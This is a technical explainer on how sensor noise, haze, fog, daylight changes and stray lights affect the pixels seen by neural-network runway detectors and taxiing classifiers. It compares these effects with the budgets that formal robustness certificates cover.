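The daylight noise has an L2 length of 14.5, and changing the reference runway's pixels to match the grass has a length of 13.5. By this measure, ordinary noise is a bigger change than deleting the runway. But the runway is still obvious in the noisy picture, because it differs from the grass by 40 grey levels and the noise is only 1.8. The two changes point in different directions. Deleting the runway shifts 7,400 pixels together and removes their contrast with the grass, while noise moves each pixel up or down at random.

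In a simple model, each possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the pictures on which the network fails lie beyond a flat boundary. The original picture is an L2 distance r from that boundary. Noise causes a failure only if it moves the picture at least r straight toward the boundary, and movement parallel to the boundary has no effect.

Let u be the arrow of length 1 pointing at the boundary. Noise δ moves the picture u₁δ₁ + u₂δ₂ + … + uₙδₙ towards it. If the pixel noises are independent and all have standard deviation s, the variance of this sum is (u₁² + … + uₙ²) · s². The squares add up to 1, so the variance is s², whatever the number of pixels. For bell-curve noise, the probability of failure is therefore:

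P(failure) = Φ(−r / s)

Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The table uses the reference camera's noise levels, 0.007 in daylight and 0.0285 at dusk.

| L2 distance to the boundary, r | Failure probability in daylight | Failure probability at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 36% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 5 in 10 trillion | 4% |
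| 0.1 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a trillion |

A distance of 0.05 is only 0.006 of a grey level per pixel when spread evenly over the reference image. An attacker who could edit the pixels directly would need a change of only that size to cause a failure. Daylight noise has a norm nearly 300 times larger, but at 30 frames per second it would cause a failure about once in 2,000 years. At dusk, the same network would fail on 4% of frames. Shot noise and read noise are independent from frame to frame, so a system that acted only on three consecutive failures would go wrong far less often, although this doesn't help against a cause that persists.

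By the model's rough estimate, the runway detector's certificate is also consistent with very different failure rates from noise, depending on how many pixels affect the output. The certificate limits each pixel's change to 0.0002, and the detector takes 65,536 pixels. Suppose the detector's decision boundary is flat, lies exactly at the certified limit, and depends equally on m pixels. The L2 distance r to the boundary is then 0.0002 × √m. If m is all 65,536 pixels, r is 0.051 and unaveraged daylight noise would cause a failure about once in 8 trillion frames. If only a tenth of the pixels matter, r is 0.016 and the failure rate is 1%. If only one pixel matters, the rate is 49%.

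### How well real networks fit the flat model

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a version of this relation for networks with curved boundaries. If the boundary is nearly flat, random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest harmful change to alter the label, where d is the number of pixel values. For the reference image, that factor is 2,048. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights and confirms the predictions on deep networks. It also covers uniform noise, the kind that rounding produces.

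Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between noise and attack, where an attacker picks the worst combination of m randomly chosen directions. The attacker then needs a change √(d/m) times as large as the smallest harmful one, so the factor falls to 10 with 1% of the directions. In tests on four networks, two of them large ImageNet classifiers, the measured changes were on average within 10% of the prediction even at m = d/100. Noise that is mostly random but slightly steered is therefore far more dangerous than pure noise.

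In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked backward from a network's error rate in noise to the distance of its nearest failure. If a network fails on a fraction μ of noisy copies of a picture, and the noise has standard deviation s, the flat model puts the boundary at a distance r = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ). With noise of 0.1 and a 1% failure rate, r is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a picture with 3,072 values lies 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far. For each test picture, the team found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest failure. Most networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the predicted line. A network trained to resist attacks deviated the most, with failures further away than predicted.

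Individual pictures can deviate much more. With noise of 0.08, an ImageNet network mislabelled a picture of a panda as one particular dog breed 0.1% of the time. The flat model predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found a different error only 0.024 away, so noise tests can miss a failure region that is close but narrow.

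Even without assumptions about the network, a noise test limits the L2 budget that can be certified around typical noisy frames. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about bell-curve noise. It implies that, for a given failure rate under 50%, no failure region keeps the typical noisy picture further from its nearest failure than one with a flat boundary. If a runway detector misses the runway in 1% of frames at a noise of 0.007, at least half of its noisy frames are within 0.016 of a failure, and no sound L2 certificate around those frames can exceed that distance.

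The converse doesn't hold without the flatness assumption, even if the boundary bends only very slightly. Suppose the boundary is 0.05 away and curves towards the picture in every direction, like the inside of a sphere of radius R. At a sideways distance L, it has come closer by about L² / (2R). Noise moves the reference picture about 14.5 sideways, so with R = 2,100 the boundary comes closer by the full 0.05, and about half of all noisy frames fail. That radius is slightly more than the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, which is 2,048, so the bend would be hard to notice over a few noise lengths.

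Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of real networks and found them almost flat except where several classes meet, but such slices would look flat here too. Ford and colleagues' tests with actual noise are stronger evidence, though they used failure rates around 1%, and aviation needs rates many orders of magnitude lower.

A landing system also has more than one boundary. Theau and Ducoffe describe a network that proposes several candidate runways. Software then keeps the one with the highest confidence, if that confidence exceeds a threshold. When two candidates have nearly equal confidence, a tiny change can switch the choice and make the position jump. If every boundary is flat and none is left out, adding up the probabilities of crossing each one gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. A thousand boundaries at a distance of 0.05 would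 produce at most one failure in 2 billion daylight frames.

Testing with simulated noise avoids such a list but can't directly demonstrate low failure rates. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) used 2,212 synthetic LARD pictures to test safety monitors for a runway detector, along with copies corrupted by Gaussian noise, fog, blur and changed brightness. Even if a detector made no mistakes on 2,212 noisy pictures, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 0.14%. Showing a rate below one in a billion this way would take 3 billion pictures without a failure.

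The tester could instead raise the noise until failures appear and extrapolate. If 1% of pictures fail at a noise of 0.02, the flat model gives r = 0.047 and about 15 failures per trillion frames at the daylight noise of 0.007. That estimate assumes the boundary stays flat well beyond anything the tester observed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) bases training on a similar compromise, probabilistic robustness, in which a network must withstand most perturbations in a set but may fail on a small share of them.

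### Averaging pixels into the network input

Certified budgets apply to the network input, where noise is usually much smaller than in the camera image because of resizing. Averaging k pixels with independent noise divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k. In the taxiway classifier that Elboher and colleagues tested, each input pixel corresponds to 49 camera pixels, so plain averaging would reduce daylight noise of 1.8 grey levels to 0.26.

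Each input pixel is the average of about 5.4 camera pixels in the reference approach when the crop is resized as in Balduzzi and colleagues' system. The table compares the three images for the reference camera. The "largest deviation" is the size that about one pixel per picture exceeds.

| Image | Camera pixels averaged | Daylight noise (grey levels) | Largest deviation in daylight (grey levels) | L2 length in daylight | Largest deviation at dusk (grey levels) |
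|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference image, 2048 × 2048 | 1 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 14.5 | 38 |
| Runway crop, 128 × 128 | 5.4 | 0.78 | 3.1 | 0.39 | 12.5 |
| Taxiing crop, 32 × 32 | 49 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 3.4 |

Ordinary daylight noise fits easily inside an 8/255 ball at the input of the runway network, but not in the full camera image. At dusk, it doesn't fit at the network input either, because about 170 of the 16,384 pixels change by more than 8/255.

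Ordinary sensor noise fits inside the certified budget for the taxiing classifier. Marabou proved 235 pictures safe against changes of up to 12.75 grey levels per pixel, about 15 times the largest daylight noise deviation at the classifier's input. Elboher and colleagues, however, use "noise" to mean any change within an L-infinity ball, including the worst one. Their smallest noise budget is about 50 times the standard deviation of daylight sensor noise after averaging, so the counterexamples they found at that budget reveal little about sensor noise.

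The runway detector's budgets are too small for averaging to help much. For noise to stay within 0.2 grey levels on all 65,536 input pixels of a typical frame, each one would have to be the average of about 1,460 camera pixels. That would take a 96-megapixel camera with every pixel used. At 0.05 grey levels, the budget at which all the boxes passed, the camera would need 1.5 billion pixels.

Plain averaging does not change the failure probability in the flat model. Moving an input pixel by a given amount requires moving each of its k camera pixels by that amount, so the distance in the camera image is √k times the distance at the input. The noise is also √k times larger in the camera image, so the ratio r / s stays the same. For the taxiing crop, a distance of 0.05 at the input corresponds to 0.35 in the camera image, which is about 50 standard deviations of daylight noise.

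How much noise resizing removes depends on the method. If each output pixel is a weighted sum of camera pixels, each with noise s, its noise is s · √(w₁² + w₂² + …), where the w's are the weights. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel, so it keeps all the noise. Simple bilinear resizing blends four neighbouring pixels, so it can at best halve the noise, even when it shrinks a picture sevenfold and skips most of the camera's pixels.

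### Denoising, sharpening and compression

Averaging reduces noise this much only if each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours'. Camera processing often breaks that condition, and EMVA's standard lists denoising, sharpening, and filling in the missing colours of a colour sensor as typical causes. If a camera first smooths its picture by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it, the noise falls from 1.8 to 0.6 grey levels. Resizing the picture by averaging over 7 by 7 pixels would then reduce independent noise by another factor of 7, to 0.09. But neighbouring pixels now share most of their noise, so it falls only to 0.22, slightly below the 0.26 that resizing achieves without smoothing.

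Sharpening increases noise. A common filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four nearest neighbours, which raises the noise by a factor of √(25 + 4) ≈ 5.4. On the reference camera, noise rises from 1.8 grey levels to 9.7.

These effects make a data sheet a poor guide to the noise that a network sees. FLIR measures its cameras with image processing switched off, as its *EMVA 1288 Imaging Performance* states for another model. Jaehne's *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* notes that a growing number of cameras no longer fit a simple linear model without preprocessing, so the standard's latest release added a more general method. Training pictures are also a poor guide, because the images in standard datasets have already been through noise reduction and other processing, as Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) point out in *All You Need is RAW*.

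Compression errors are harder to predict because they depend on the picture's content. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures with severe Gaussian noise. It labelled 57% correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the publicly released versions, which were stored as JPEG files. People could hardly see the difference, and nobody had designed it to fool the network. The team also tested several image-processing defences that other researchers had proposed against attacks, including JPEG compression, denoising and random resizing, but none improved accuracy on noisy pictures.

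A better way to set a noise budget is to apply the two-picture method at the network input. An engineer would point the camera at a still scene, run many frames through the full processing chain, and measure how much each input pixel varies and how strongly neighbouring pixels vary together. The flat model still applies, and the failure probability is Φ(−r / s(u)), where s(u) is the standard deviation of the measured noise in the direction of the nearest failure. An L-infinity budget meant to contain the noise would need to be four to five times the standard deviation of the noisiest input pixels.

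Subtracting one frame from another cancels the fixed pattern, so the engineer would have to measure it separately by averaging frames. In EMVA's sample data sheet, sensitivity differences between pixels amount to 24 electrons in a half-full pixel, compared with 71 for shot noise. Averaging about nine frames brings the shot noise below the fixed pattern, which averaging doesn't reduce.

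## How far do haze, fog and changing daylight move the pixels?

Haze that limits visibility to 10 km brightens the runway in the reference approach by about 68 grey levels, while typical daylight sensor noise is less than 2 levels. Haze also shifts all the runway and grass pixels in the same direction, so averaging them reduces the noise but not the effect of the haze.

### Koschmieder's law

Air between a camera and a runway removes some of the runway's light, mostly by scattering it out of the line of sight. It also scatters daylight into the line of sight, and meteorologists call this added light airlight. Distant hills look pale because most of the light that seems to come from them is airlight.

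Suppose light with pixel value I enters a thin slice of air of thickness Δx. The slice removes a fraction σΔx of that light, where σ is the extinction coefficient of the air. It also adds airlight equal to σΔx · A, where A is the value the camera would record for an endless depth of the same air, roughly that of the sky at the horizon. The net change is σΔx · (A − I), so every slice moves the value the same fraction of the remaining way towards A. Over a distance d, an object with a true value of J therefore appears as:

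I = J · t + A · (1 − t),  with  t = exp(−σd)

The transmittance t is the fraction of the object's light that survives the trip. This is Koschmieder's law, which dates from 1924.

Weather stations don't report σ directly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which air reduces a light beam to 5% of its strength. Setting exp(−σ · MOR) to 0.05 gives σ = ln(20) / MOR, or about 3 / MOR, as WMO's *Measurement of Visibility* explains. The transmittance is then:

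t = exp(−3d / MOR)

Some papers use a different constant. *UniSER* (2025), which describes a model for removing haze and similar effects from photographs, uses 3.912 instead of 3 because it follows an older definition of visibility that sets the limit at 2% contrast instead of 5%. For a stated visibility of 10 km, this choice changes the result below by 11 grey levels, so a haze certificate has to specify its definition of visibility.

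### Haze over the reference runway

Suppose the runway has a value of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale (grey level 64), the airlight has a value of 0.7, and the runway threshold is 3 km away. At a visibility of 10 km, t = exp(−0.9) ≈ 0.41, and the runway pixel becomes 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.7 × 0.59 ≈ 0.52. This is a rise of 0.267, or 68 grey levels.

The table assumes that the grass is 40 grey levels darker than the runway when there is no haze.

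| Visibility (MOR) | Transmittance over 3 km | Runway pixel (grey level) | Shift from the haze-free view | Contrast between runway and grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No haze | 1.00 | 64 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 km | 0.84 | 83 | 19 | 33 |
| 20 km | 0.64 | 105 | 42 | 26 |
| 10 km | 0.41 | 132 | 68 | 16 |
| 5 km | 0.17 | 160 | 96 | 6.6 |
| 3 km | 0.05 | 173 | 109 | 2.0 |
| 1 km | 0.0001 | 178 | 115 | 0.005 |

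For a picture taken at 10 km visibility, a budget of 8/255 covers the change in the runway pixels until visibility falls to about 8.3 km. Grass is darker, so its pixels change faster and reach the limit at about 8.7 km. The runway detector's largest budget, 0.2 grey levels, covers a fall in visibility of about 50 m. Flying 100 m closer at constant visibility changes the runway threshold's pixels by 1.4 grey levels, seven times that budget, because there is less haze in between.

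The reference distance is close to the worst case, because a small change in visibility most affects pixels at a distance of MOR / 3, which is 3.3 km when visibility is 10 km. Nearby objects change much less. At 100 m, even a black pixel changes by at most 12.75 grey levels as visibility falls from unlimited to about 4 km. Elboher and colleagues certified 235 taxiing pictures at that budget, so the certificates could cover a good deal of real haze.

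Weather reports are too coarse to place a picture inside such a ball. WMO notes that the visibility scale for civil aviation may stop at 10 km. The top reading then covers every row of the table from 10 km upwards, a spread of 68 grey levels. Reports for general forecasting use steps of 1 km between 6 and 30 km, and the step from 10 to 9 km shifts the runway by 4.4 grey levels. The landing case study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* limits its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is specified to work, to clear daylight without adverse weather such as fog. Unless the domain also has a visibility limit, it includes most of the 68-level spread.

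Haze also shrinks the largest budget that any certificate could soundly cover. For an L-infinity budget, that limit is half the contrast between runway and grass, so it falls from 20 grey levels without haze to about 8 at 10 km visibility. In thicker haze, no network can have a sound certificate for detecting this runway at the usual budget of 8/255.

### Fog

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses the official definition of fog, which is visibility below 1 km. The reference runway disappears well before that, because its contrast with the grass falls below one grey level at a visibility of about 2.4 km, although averaging over many pixels could still reveal a runway slightly fainter than that. At 1 km visibility, everything beyond 3 km is an even grey, apart from any lights.

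The runway reappears as the aircraft gets closer. In the same fog, 500 m from the threshold, t is 0.22, a runway pixel is 89 grey levels above its haze-free value, and the contrast with the grass is 9 levels. An 8/255 budget covers the further change in pixel values if the fog thickens and visibility drops from 1,000 m to about 800 m.

Detectors tend to fail over a narrow range of fog densities, as the exponential in the formula suggests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten strengths of synthetic fog to videos of drones and ran a YOLO detector on them. Its mean average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. Adding foggy images to the training data raised the score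 by up to 0.32 in fog and lowered it by 9.1% in clear air, but the detector still collapsed in the thickest fog. The synthetic fog is thickest at the centre of each image regardless of how far away things are, so its strengths don't correspond to visibilities in metres.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

Koschmieder's law describes light, so the calculation above assumes that pixel values are proportional to light. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016), a survey of methods for removing haze, states the same assumption in its derivation. The reference camera's pixel values are proportional to light, but many cameras apply a tone curve. After the sRGB curve, the shift at 10 km visibility is 53 grey levels instead of 68, and a budget of 8/255 covers a drop in visibility from 10 km to 7.4 km.

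An airlight of 0.7 is plausible for fog. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two driving datasets and found average airlight of about 0.64 in one and 0.85 in the other. Those values would shift pixels by 59 and 91 grey levels, respectively, at 10 km. The measurements come from processed photographs with varying exposure, so they give only a rough range.

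According to WMO, the law requires uniform illumination along the line of sight and scattering that doesn't depend on the horizontal direction of view. A low sun violates the second condition because haze droplets scatter light mostly forwards, so the air looks much brighter towards the sun than away from it. If turning towards the sun raised the airlight from 0.7 to 0.85, the reference runway would brighten by another 23 levels at 10 km visibility.

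Haze density also usually varies with height. *UniSER* models it as falling exponentially, dropping to 37% over a scale height H. For the reference camera, which looks down from 157 m, an H of 1,000 m reduces the shift at 10 km visibility only from 68 to 65 grey levels. But if fog lies close to the ground, with H at 50 m and surface visibility at 1 km, the camera looks through clear air for much of the way. In that case t is 0.06 instead of 0.0001, and the runway keeps a contrast of 2.6 grey levels. A visibility sensor on the airfield would report the same number in this fog as in fog of uniform density.

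Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, point out that the derivation treats light scattered out of the line of sight as lost. In thick fog, light scattered slightly forwards from neighbouring parts of a large object replaces some of that light. The object's broad contrast then fades more slowly than the law predicts, while its edges and fine details fade at the predicted rate. Lee and Shang conclude that the law works for ordinary objects seen from tens of kilometres away but fails for large objects at a few hundred metres. A detector might therefore still find a runway in fog after its edges have become too faint for the network that marks its corners.

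### Sun, cloud and automatic exposure

At a fixed exposure, a change in daylight multiplies pixel values, as a change in exposure does. A 12.5% change in light is enough for the runway pixel at level 64 to use up a budget of 8. Direct sunlight on flat ground is proportional to the sine of the sun's height above the horizon, so if we ignore light from the sky, a rise from 30 to 34 degrees produces about that change. The sun moves 15 degrees an hour, so it can climb that far in about 17 minutes. At 10 km visibility, the runway pixel is at 132, and a 6% change in light uses up the same budget.

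Cloud shadows are stronger and have edges. A cloud that blocks half the light takes the runway from 64 to 32 and the grass from 24 to 12. If it blocks 63%, shaded runway is as bright as sunlit grass, and the edge of the runway can disappear where the two meet. The shadow's own edge may also cross the runway and look like the runway's end.

Automatic exposure offsets a uniform change in light almost completely, though the image is noisier when the light is low. It helps less with haze. Suppose the top half of the reference frame is sky at 0.7, the bottom half is grass, and the camera keeps the frame's average constant. At 10 km visibility, haze lifts the grass from 24 to about 95 on average, which is less than it does at the runway because most of the rows show closer ground. The camera reduces its exposure by 26% to compensate. The runway then appears at 98 instead of 132, which halves its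 shift to 34 levels, but the sky darkens by 46. Automatic exposure also lets a change in one part of the picture affect the rest, so a bright cloud entering the frame makes the runway darker.

Flight simulators can change the light while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for runway approaches that varies the weather and renders morning, noon and dusk with the same flight path, cameras and runway. Subtracting one such picture from another shows how much each pixel's value changes. This is hard to do with photographs from real flights because the aircraft never returns to exactly the same position.

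The best evidence of how daylight affects an aircraft network comes from taxiing. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated runs with random starting positions, times of day, cloud types and amounts of rain. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera on the right wing to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

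Poor light explained TaxiNet's early-morning failures. But TaxiNet also did badly from 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, when the runway was bright, and it did better at that time under dark cloud. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every failed case succeeded, so the errors came from the network.

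Retraining on the same number of pictures, drawn from the full range of conditions, raised the success rate to 82% and made performance steady throughout the day. One retrained version left the runway in only 0.6% of runs. A limit on the picture's average brightness would not have caught this fault, because a shadow's effect depends on where it falls. The same is true on an approach, where the shadows that matter come from clouds, hills and buildings instead of the aircraft itself.

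### A few numbers, millions of pixels

Fremont and colleagues described every scene with six numbers, only three of which concerned weather and time of day. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a later study of TaxiNet, used two, time of day (three values) and cloud condition (two values), for six combinations. Describing haze over the reference runway takes two numbers, visibility and airlight, and exposure adds a third. Once those are fixed, the law determines every pixel's value from its distance and its haze-free value, so pixels at similar distances that start out equal stay equal.

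An L-infinity ball lets each pixel change independently. A ball around the haze-free picture needs a radius of at least 68 grey levels on the runway, and more on the grass, to include the picture at 10 km visibility. That ball also contains the alternating patterns that no lens could produce, now with swings of 68 levels or more. It contains another picture in which the runway has vanished into the grass and a second runway has appeared beside it, so no network could pass verification over the whole ball, however good the proof method.

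The L2 norm has the same problem. Haze at 10 km visibility changes the runway's 7,400 pixels by an L2 norm of at least 23, more than the 13.5 needed to delete the runway.

The ball contains far more pictures than changes in haze density can produce. As haze thickens, each pixel moves only towards the airlight, so its 8-bit value changes at most 255 times. For a monochrome crop of 128 by 128 pixels, with the airlight and distances fixed, varying the haze density therefore produces at most 16,384 × 255 ≈ 4.2 million different 8-bit pictures. A computer running a network on 1,000 pictures a second could process them all in 70 minutes. For the same crop, the number of pictures in a ball of radius 68 has around 35,000 digits.

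Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a tool called VeriVis on this idea. It works out every distinct picture that a change such as rotation, blur or brightness can produce after rounding, and runs the network on each. For a 299 by 299 picture rotated by up to 2 degrees either way, it needs to check at most 95,496 angles. A larger network makes each run slower but doesn't add runs. Because VeriVis only needs to run the network, it could also test commercial image services whose internals were hidden. Across fifteen systems, it verified an average of 31.7% of the test pictures and found thousands of errors on the others.

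### DeepCert

Haze fits well into a formal verifier too. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, blend every pixel x with a fixed haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C

Here ε runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (a solid colour) and is not a pixel budget. The equation is Koschmieder's law with C as the airlight and ε = 1 − t, if everything in the picture is at the same distance. For the reference threshold at 10 km visibility, ε is 0.59. The contrast reduction that Elboher and colleagues certified has the same form, but it blends towards grey level 66, which is much darker than daylight haze.

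Paterson and colleagues added this equation to the verifier Marabou as a constraint on the network's input. For small classifiers of speed-limit signs, they compared the smallest amount of haze that caused an error with the smallest L-infinity change that caused one. The table shows three of their pictures. The last two columns convert the haze into the visibility that would produce the same ε over 3 km.

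| Picture | L-infinity limit in grey levels, networks 1A and 1B | Haze limit ε, networks 1A and 1B | Equivalent visibility for 1A | Equivalent visibility for 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.623 and 0.525 | 9 km | 12 km |
| 114 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.451 and 0.225 | 15 km | 35 km |
| 52 | 1.5 and 2.6 | 0.830 and 0.654 | 5 km | 8 km |

For picture 4, network 1B withstands three times the pixel change that 1A does but less haze. For picture 114, the two networks have equal pixel limits, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. The pixel budget is therefore a poor guide to which network would handle weather better. The haze limits also allow much larger pixel changes. An ε of 0.451 shifts the reference runway pixel by 52 grey levels, about 100 times the L-infinity limit for the same picture.

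Some of the apparent robustness was accidental. Two larger networks labelled a solid haze-coloured picture as one particular speed limit, so pictures of that sign seemed almost immune to haze. A runway detector that always reported a runway in the middle of the frame would pass a haze test in the same way. In thick enough fog, the correct output is that no runway is visible, so a certificate has to define the point at which the acceptable output changes.

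For 30 speed-sign pictures tested on each of the two small networks, Marabou found the same limits as ordinary testing, which tries one haze level at a time and narrows in on the point of failure. For one CIFAR-10 picture, testing put the limit at an ε of 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723. The network gave the right label again at 0.18 before failing for good. Over 3 km, an ε of 0.0723 corresponds to a visibility of about 120 km, which is exceptionally clear air. One such case among a few dozen pictures is little evidence about how common these gaps are, but it shows that a network can label a picture correctly in heavy haze and still get it wrong in lighter haze.

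Assuming one distance works for a road sign that fills the picture, but the reference runway extends from 3 to 6 km from the camera. Because the far end is twice as far away as the threshold, its transmittance t is the square of the threshold's. At 10 km visibility, t is 0.41 at the threshold and 0.17 at the far end. Identical tarmac therefore looks 28 grey levels brighter at the far end, and no single value of ε reproduces that gradient.

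### Blending between rendered pictures

One way to include distance is to let a simulator handle it. In Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, small networks steer a simulated car from camera pictures alone. At each point along a road, the researchers rendered one picture in clear conditions and another from the same position in fog, at night or under a low sun. They then defined a whole range of conditions by blending the two:

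x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear),  with s between 0 and 1

The strength s is the only unknown. A verifier based on CROWN divided the range of s into 16 slices and calculated how far the steering could drift in each. With only four slices, one bound came out 7% over the tolerance. The team averaged the drift along the road and compared it with the amount that would take the car out of its lane. In an earlier version, they had judged each network by its worst single frame, which rejected networks that drove well.

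They had also tried Koschmieder's formula in place of rendered fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy road with an R-squared of 0.848, explaining about 85% of the variation in the pixels. Yet the networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, so the team dropped it. The remaining 15% evidently contained something that affected steering. But the simulator's fog is also a model, so the experiment can't show which fog makes a network behave more as it would in real fog.

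Blending between two haze levels introduces its own error. Over the reference threshold, a half-strength blend between no haze and 10 km visibility looks the same as real haze with about 26 km visibility. At the far end of the runway, however, the blend is 10 grey levels darker than that haze would be. This error exceeds the 8/255 budget, even though the blend is exact at no haze and at 10 km visibility.

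On a simulated highway, the calculated bounds agreed with test drives in all six informative cases, and full strength was the worst single strength in each. On a main road with tighter corners, the network trained only in clear conditions stayed within the steering-drift tolerance in full-strength fog and low sun, but exceeded it at intermediate strengths. In fog, its drift peaked at 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41, compared with 0.69 times at full strength. Under a low sun, it peaked at 1.87 times the tolerance at s = 0.60, compared with 0.37 times at full strength.

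The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strengths. That explanation is doubtful because the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated drift was within tolerance. The averaged measure may not have captured what went wrong on the road. The team has not yet driven the intermediate strengths and describes this evidence as preliminary. Still, the calculation shows that checking only the rendered condition would have passed a network whose drift exceeds the tolerance elsewhere in the range.

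The network trained in all conditions drove the main road safely in fog and at night, but the verifier didn't certify it for either. No single strength of either condition took it outside the tolerance, but the verifier also covered cases in which the strength changed freely between the 133 points along the road, and in some of those all the errors pushed the car the same way. Night doesn't change like that. Real fog can be patchy, but each patch covers some distance, so limiting how quickly the strength may change along the road would exclude the least realistic combinations.

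## What do false, misplaced or dazzling lights do to the image?

Haze shifts every pixel that shows distant ground. A distant lamp changes only about nine pixels, but at night it can turn them from black to white. Lamps near an airport can resemble runway lighting. Light from a very bright source can scatter inside the lens and cover much of the image with flare. A light pointed at the camera can saturate part or all of the frame, which engineers call dazzle.

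### How bright a distant lamp looks

A lamp's intensity I, the strength of its light in one direction, is measured in candelas (cd). Illuminance E, the light that arrives on each square metre of a surface facing the lamp, is measured in lux. At a distance of d metres:

E = I · t / d²

The transmittance t is the same one that dims the runway in haze, and the d² appears because the light spreads out as it travels. Meteorologists call this relation Allard's law.

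A suitable lamp for the reference approach has an intensity of 10,000 cd. *UFC 3-535-01*, the US military's criteria for airfield lighting, gives that figure as the minimum average for the main beam of a typical runway edge light. In clear air, the lamp produces 10,000 / 3,000² ≈ 0.0011 lux at the camera from 3 km away.

Bright sunshine delivers about 100,000 lux, and concrete that reflects 30% of it has a surface brightness of roughly 10,000 cd per square metre. One pixel of the reference camera spans 0.0002 by 0.0002 radians, so it receives 10,000 × 0.0002² = 0.0004 lux from the concrete. The lamp therefore sends the camera as much light as 2.8 pixels of sunlit concrete. If a runway pixel is at grey level 64, as in the haze example, the lamp adds 2.8 × 64 ≈ 178 levels in total. If lens blur spreads these evenly over a block of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel rises by about 20 levels, two and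 a half times the usual budget of 8.

Weaker lamps are almost invisible by day. The US criteria in *UFC 3-535-01* require an average of 10,000 cd from high-intensity threshold lights but only 100 cd from medium-intensity ones. At 3 km, a 100 cd lamp adds 0.2 of a grey level per pixel, as much as the runway detector's largest certified budget.

Haze dims the lamp and the runway's contrast with the grass by the same factor. At 10 km visibility, the 10,000 cd lamp adds 8 levels instead of 20 and the contrast falls from 40 to 16, so the lamp still stands out half as much as the runway. In clear air, concrete looks equally bright from any distance because each pixel covers less ground as the aircraft gets closer, but a lamp's light stays in the same few pixels and grows as 1/d². At 1 km, the lamp adds 178 levels to each of the nine pixels, raising a runway pixel from 64 to 242.

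At night the camera raises its gain. At 16 times the daylight gain, as in the dusk example, a pixel reaches 255 at 625 electrons instead of 10,000. Even if the exposure time is unchanged, the lamp puts about 770 electrons into each of its nine pixels, so all nine saturate. On a dark scene, this change has an L-infinity size close to 1, which is the full scale, and an L2 length close to √9 = 3. If the airport dimmed the lamp to a tenth of full intensity, the spot would still rise by 31 levels, about four times the customary budget.

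Fog hides lamps at night far less than it hides the runway by day. At 1 km visibility, the lamp 3 km away delivers about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ lux. According to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry on *threshold illuminance*, an eye adapted to darkness can usually see a steady light of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ lux, so the lamp is just at the limit of visibility. At its daylight exposure time, the reference camera would collect about one electron from the lamp, less than the read noise of a single pixel, so a pilot may see a light that the camera misses.

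### Lights that look like a runway

At night, a runway seen from the reference position is mostly two rows of bright spots. If the edge lights are 60 m apart, a common spacing, successive lamps are about five pixel rows apart near the threshold and little more than one at the far end. From about 1 km past the threshold, the spots, each 3 by 3 pixels, touch and merge into lines. Street lamps along a straight road do the same, so a road can look like a runway. A person with normal eyesight resolves about 0.3 milliradian, slightly worse than the camera's 0.2, so pilots face the same ambiguity.

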